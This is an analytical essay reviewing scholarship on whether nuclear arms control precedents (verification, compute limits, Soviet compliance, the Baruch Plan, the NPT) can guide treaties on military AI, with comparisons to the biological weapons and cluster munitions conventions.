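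Nuclear inspections also began on a small scale. At first, the IAEA inspected only research reactors. It gained much wider powers after Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to.

The argument holds only if engineers first develop chip checks that are private, secure and affordable. Baker also notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. That record is reassuring, but the systems were not severely tested, because neither superpower is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed.

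Daley doubts that better technology would necessarily make agreement easier. If the United States and China had to declare every training run above a certain size, each might want data on the other's chips, network traffic and electricity use to check the declarations. The same data could reveal which sites do national security work and how quickly the other country could assemble computing power in a crisis. AI would make such inferences easier, and a rival could keep the data and analyse them again years later with stronger systems.

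A government that feared this would share less. Its rival would then be less sure that it was complying and would ask for more access, while domestic opponents of the agreement could cite the doubt as a reason to reject it. During the test-ban debates, opponents stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but they assumed the conditions that would make cheating easiest.

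As a partial remedy, Daley proposes letting the inspected country confirm exactly what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. In Daley's view, it is still conjecture whether this is possible against a hostile state.

The neutron detector shows that a better instrument does not always expose more secrets, so Daley's spiral is not inevitable. But the detector only had to distinguish one warhead from three, and a computing centre's records contain far more information. Baker's and Daley's arguments both depend on technology that would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, but they differ more on what would happen if that technology worked. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are closer to Baker, arguing that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. Panda and McKeon, like Daley, think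 the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were political, and the bargaining of 1963 supports their view.

### Chips and fissile material

Chips share some of the advantages that plutonium and enriched uranium offer inspectors. They are physical objects, the advanced ones are hard to make, and a large training run needs many of them. But physics roughly fixes the amount of fissile material a bomb needs. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as enough for one weapon. Critics say that a half or even an eighth of that could be enough, but the amount needed doesn't fall every year.

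The computation needed for a given AI ability falls over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite evidence that the amount needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If a treaty capped computation and that rate continued, after three years a developer could stay within the cap and match a system that would have needed sixteen times as much computation when the cap was set. The rate may differ for other kinds of AI, but the limit would need regular revision.

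It is also unclear how far such a limit would constrain armed forces. The model that recognises targets for a small drone has to run on the drone's own processor, and a country could probably train it with far less computation than any limit would allow. A limit would affect command-support models more, because defence contractors have partnered with AI companies to use their most advanced models. It could slow the development of these models, but it would slow their civilian uses equally, and an army could still use any permitted model to choose targets.

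The limit would also lose much of its force once training was over. Running a finished model takes far less computation than training it, and anyone who obtains a copy can adapt it cheaply. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities without a new training run when they use more computation on a problem. A limit on computation might therefore delay the most capable military systems, but inspectors in the invented treaty still could not tell the 200 drones from the 800.

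### How often states have accepted inspection

States have often agreed to limits without any means of checking them. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, they can only raise concerns with each other, and at the lowest there is no oversight. Nearly 40% were at the lowest level, more than at any other.

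According to the analysis, the number of new agreements with independent verification rose and then fell. States concluded 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. Tefera and colleagues conclude that such agreements require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. The IAEA and the inspectors of the chemical weapons treaty still carry out inspections under older agreements.

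They wrongly list SALT among the achievements of an era of "independent inspection". Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, confirm that SALT I relied exclusively on national technical means and that SALT II was meant to do the same. The INF Treaty and START, also on their list, did have inspectors, but these were Americans and Soviets checking each other, not an independent body.

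Correcting SALT's classification would not change the 40% figure, because SALT I had a commission where the two governments could discuss compliance, and this places it above the lowest level. The count of 17 is less certain, since it may include other treaties under which rivals inspected each other. The analysis came from a two-day online event, described on the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page, and its categories are best treated as a first attempt.

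Another team at the event avoided this problem by scoring national technical means and the independence of inspectors separately. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, rated the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I scored highest, at about 59, followed by New START at 57 and the INF Treaty at 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The exact scores depend on weights the team chose. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. The team attributes the highest scores mainly to political symmetry, meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union had the same reason to demand strict checks and the same ability to insist on them.

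Inspected states also need a way to dispute what inspectors find. *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that the right to dispute findings has grown more slowly than the power to monitor. Mayhew and colleagues partly blame the collapse of the INF Treaty on the failure of the United States and Russia to make full use of the commission meant to settle such disputes. Disputes over military AI could be harder to settle, because a government accused of letting a drone attack without approval could plausibly blame a software fault.

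## Do the differences between AI and nuclear weapons defeat the comparison?

The differences defeat some uses of the comparison. An AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) looks unworkable because the NPT depends on keeping a scarce material away from most states. A narrow rule between nuclear rivals, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, withstands most objections. Some critics go further and argue that nuclear treaties never restrained the Soviet Union, or that the comparison misleads governments even where it is accurate.

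### A technology with many uses

The most common objection is that military AI lacks the conditions that made nuclear restraint possible. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, first point out that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear fission also has civilian uses, but nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and nuclear weapons matter far more in world politics than nuclear power does.

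They also argue that no ingredient of AI is as easy to keep from others as plutonium or enriched uranium. In their view the non-proliferation regime is an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Advanced chips come closest, since Taiwan's TSMC dominates their production and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Many armies may not need the best chips if models that anyone can download are good enough for logistics, intelligence and autonomous systems.

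Finally, the military value of AI increases gradually as the technology improves. A slightly better target-recognition model makes an army's targeting only slightly better. By contrast, even one crude nuclear bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, so the first bomb is an obvious line for diplomats to defend.

These arguments are persuasive against an AI version of the NPT, which is what Horowitz and Kahn have in mind, but less so against other kinds of arms control. The INF Treaty banned missiles of a certain range without restricting rocketry, trucks or guidance computers. New START dealt only with matters of degree, since both countries already had nuclear weapons and were negotiating how many warheads to deploy. An agreement on military AI could likewise restrict one use without restricting the underlying technology.

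The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists and gives an idea of what such a restriction would involve. The participants doubted that anyone could build an AI equivalent of the whole non-proliferation regime, but they saw clear red lines for some nuclear uses. They listed eight uses of AI in nuclear forces. Software that predicts when a part will fail is among the safer ones, and a fully automated launch authority is the most dangerous.

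But the uses overlap. A president could keep the sole right to order a launch while AI combined the sensor data that showed an attack and drafted the possible responses. The report therefore recommends "firebreaks", under which a tool approved for support work would need new tests and new permission before anyone moved it closer to the decision. A treaty would have to specify where those breaks are, and two governments might not want to describe their command systems in enough detail to do so. A rule this narrow would also not cover most military AI, including all autonomous drones.

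### Private firms, speed and the lack of a Hiroshima

Critics often add that companies lead AI development, that AI advances faster than diplomacy, and that no disaster has made governments agree on the danger. Fujimoto and Benz take the first two points from a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. All three points are true of AI research, but not equally true of the weapons that armies deploy.

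Corporate control of AI matters most for limits on research. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Manhattan Project cost less than $50 billion, while current investment in AI data centres exceeds $400 billion, most of it private. A treaty limiting research would therefore have to bind private companies. Armies, however, choose which weapons to deploy, whoever made them. The United States agreed to limit its Minuteman and Trident missiles even though private companies, Boeing and Lockheed, built them.

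Command-support models are an exception, because the armed forces adapt them from commercial products and the developer may retain some control over how they are used. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave the AI company Anthropic a deadline in a dispute over the safeguards on its models. Such a company can refuse its government's demands, so it is a possible source of restraint as well as an obstacle to treaties. The roundtable participants wanted AI companies to adopt their own red lines against giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons.

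Nuclear negotiators also struggled to keep up with new technology. The SALT talks opened in November 1969, and the United States deployed its first long-range missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970. SALT I froze the number of launchers in 1972, but by then that number was no longer a good measure of how many targets each side could hit. A treaty on military AI could become outdated in the same way if it defined the forbidden system by its computing power or test scores. A rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch would avoid this problem. Armies also adopt AI much more slowly than laboratories develop it, although a software update can change an existing weapon overnight.

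AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and this affects weapons as much as research. In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that AI may spread as electricity and aviation did, with no single event marking its arrival. If drones become slightly more autonomous every year, no single year's model is likely to cause an international crisis.

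Still, the shock of 1945 did less to bring about arms control than this objection implies. The first plan for international control of nuclear energy soon failed, and the superpowers did not sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963. By then they had gone through the Cuban missile crisis, and their publics were worried about fallout. The alarm that led to the treaty came from eighteen years of living with the weapon, and military AI could cause similar alarm without an event like Hiroshima.

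### Parity and the Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, failed. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear energy and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Only the United States had the bomb at the time, and it proposed to keep its weapons until the controls were working.

Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 RAND study that Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast this with the NPT, which came after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" means and what they would gain from common restraint. This is an objection to the claim that military AI shares the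 conditions behind the nuclear bargains, based more on politics than on technology.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) blame the failure of the Baruch Plan on Cold War tension, secrecy, fears for national sovereignty and American domestic politics. Stalin already had a bomb programme, and fairer terms probably would not have persuaded him to stop it. Later agreements did not require equal forces either. When the superpowers signed the test ban in 1963, the United States had about six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union could already do it terrible damage, and that vulnerability seems to have mattered more than parity.

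The NPT was unequal in another way, since it let five countries keep their bombs. Panda argues that it succeeded because the other countries received access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. He calls finding an equivalent bargain for AI a "tall task". The obvious offer is access to advanced chips and models, but a country that expects to fight a war may value autonomous weapons more.

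The lack of parity is a bigger problem for some limits than for others. The United States leads in the most capable models, so China might see a freeze on the general capability of military AI much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. For AI in nuclear command, nuclear weapons already make both countries vulnerable, because a false warning generated by software in either capital could lead to millions of deaths in both. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) suggest that threats of sabotage could create similar vulnerability in other areas of AI, since a government would expect its rivals to disable any AI project that was about to give it dominance.

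### Whether China would comply

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, doubt that nuclear treaties restrained the Soviet Union. If they are right, those treaties are a weak precedent for limiting military AI. They argue that American courts and institutions would make the United States obey an AI treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They also think that China wants such a treaty because it is behind in models and hardware and would gain if everyone else slowed down. A freeze therefore looks like a trick to them, although the same gap could make it look unfair to Beijing.

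Their evidence about China comes from trade agreements. Their arms control evidence consists of German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and what they call the Soviet Union's "extremely poor track record" of compliance, but they don't describe any Soviet cases.

The Soviet Union committed serious violations of arms control treaties, the worst of which was its secret biological weapons programme. It also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, although the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. American satellites found it in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

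But the Soviet Union also kept promises to make large cuts. Under the INF Treaty it destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice the American total of 846, and inspectors confirmed it. Russia later made the deep cuts that START required. The missile that the United States cited when it left the INF Treaty was discovered well after the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

On this record, Moscow cheated most where nobody could inspect and complied best where inspectors were present. Better relations may explain part of the pattern, since relations were at their best in the years of close inspection. The record still contradicts the idea that dictatorships ignore treaties. It supports a narrower version of Dodge and Hochberg's case, which is that the United States should not rely on Chinese compliance with limits it cannot check. This counts against rules about what a drone's software may decide,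 because compliance with them would be hard to check.

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to join an agreement only if it gives Beijing a comparative advantage. This makes sense for a limit on overall AI capability, where one country's loss may be the other's gain, but less sense for a rule to prevent accidents. China would gain nothing by secretly allowing its own software to start a nuclear war by mistake, so such a rule needs less trust. They also overstate the legal asymmetry, because a democracy can leave a treaty it no longer likes, as the United States left the ABM and INF treaties.

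### Whether the comparison misdirects policy

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies, though accurate in places, are leading AI policymakers in the wrong direction. She names three parts of the comparison that need more scrutiny: command and control, safety, and talk of a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have more time and room to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

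She finds the comparison partly useful for command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a powerful model. But a nuclear weapon kills directly, whereas a released model does its harm later, through the people who misuse it. Gibbons quotes a related point from Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026 that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a powerful capability that people can put to general use and improve.

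In a podcast the following month, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Horowitz and Kahn think that pursuing an international agency modelled on the IAEA takes time from more practical work, such as technical standards and rules for particular industries.

These criticisms are mostly about civilian AI. Armies do not release their targeting systems to the public, and the officials who negotiate on autonomous weapons are seldom those who would write safety standards for consumer products. The advice to start at home does apply to armed forces, but they can follow it and still pursue arms control. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, and the convention against them followed in 1972. An army that had already written and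 tested its own limits on AI would also know better what it could promise a rival.

The objection that the nuclear analogy can support opposite policies is harder to dismiss. An official who hears that AI is like nuclear weapons may think of New START and favor limits, or think of the Manhattan Project and favor building military AI first. Advocates of limits can reduce the confusion by naming the treaty they want to copy, but some politicians may still take the comparison as a reason to race.

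### What a looser comparison can do

Hatz accepts most of the differences but still defends the comparison. In the works she reviews, she finds three uses of nuclear history that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons.

- **Concepts.** Nuclear strategy provides a vocabulary for describing rivalry. For example, a planner can use the idea of assured retaliation to ask whether AI that finds hidden missiles would tempt either side to strike first. AI does not have to resemble a bomb for the question to make sense.
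- **Warnings.** The Baruch Plan is a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. Toby Ord's 2022 study of the Manhattan Project adds another. Soviet spies got through even the security at Los Alamos, so a government should not count on keeping an AI breakthrough secret for long.
- **Options.** The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy while the war was still going on. Ambitious proposals for AI seem less eccentric when statesmen have discussed similar ones before.

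This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives much weaker support to treaty proposals. Concepts help negotiators describe a problem, but governments that understand it perfectly can still refuse to limit anything. Many of the warnings count against particular agreements. The history of radical plans makes a treaty easier to discuss but, as Bohr's failure shows, no easier to conclude. Anyone proposing a limit on military AI still has to show that the relevant conditions hold for that limit.

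Hatz's sample also bears only indirectly on this question. She selected works that draw explicitly on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it's not surprising that they treat the history as useful. She left out works that argue for extending existing agreements or law to AI-enabled weapons, the approach much of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons has taken.

Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons for choosing nuclear precedents over others: military AI poses existential risks comparable to those of nuclear weapons, nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building checks they could both accept, and AI researchers already understand ideas such as deterrence. The long record is the best reason because it concerns agreements between rivals. The claim about existential risk is plausible for AI in nuclear command but not for a drone that attacks a single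 vehicle. Familiarity makes the comparison easy to explain but doesn't show that it is correct. Fujimoto and Benz themselves say that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and they point to confidence-building measures as another tool.

### Biological weapons and cluster munitions

Biological weapons, like military AI, rely on equipment and knowledge that also serve medicine and industry, and this overlap is what troubles Horowitz and Kahn most about AI. The 1972 convention deals with it by defining what is forbidden according to purpose. It bans biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. A treaty on military AI could likewise ban, say, any system intended to select and attack people without human approval, whatever software it used.

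Under such a definition, compliance depends partly on intentions, which inspectors can't see. The convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union took advantage of that. Most governments had also concluded that germs were slow, unpredictable and not much use in battle, so they lost little by giving them up. Armies do not think this about autonomous drones. If biological weapons are the right precedent, nearly every state might accept a ban on the most repellent or least useful kinds of military AI, and a few would secretly break it. On the same precedent, states would not agree to ban AI weapons that win battles.

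In 2008, willing states banned cluster munitions without the major military powers, even though the weapons were useful and armies still use them. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode kill civilians for years afterwards. Willing states could ban autonomous weapons in the same way, because many countries favour binding rules on them.

The stigma had some effect in countries outside the treaty. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them after the US government held up sales to Saudi Arabia. But Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. An autonomous weapons treaty made in this way would probably discourage some companies and many smaller armies, while the countries most likely to build the weapons in large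 numbers did not join.

The 2008 treaty also exempts certain munitions that carry fewer than ten small bombs if, among other conditions, each bomb can detect and engage a single target by itself. The negotiators regarded that ability as a safeguard for civilians, because a bomb designed to detect a vehicle is less likely to be left lying in a field. This exemption is awkward for anyone who wants to copy the treaty, because opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons make a similar argument about precision and can cite a humanitarian treaty to support it.
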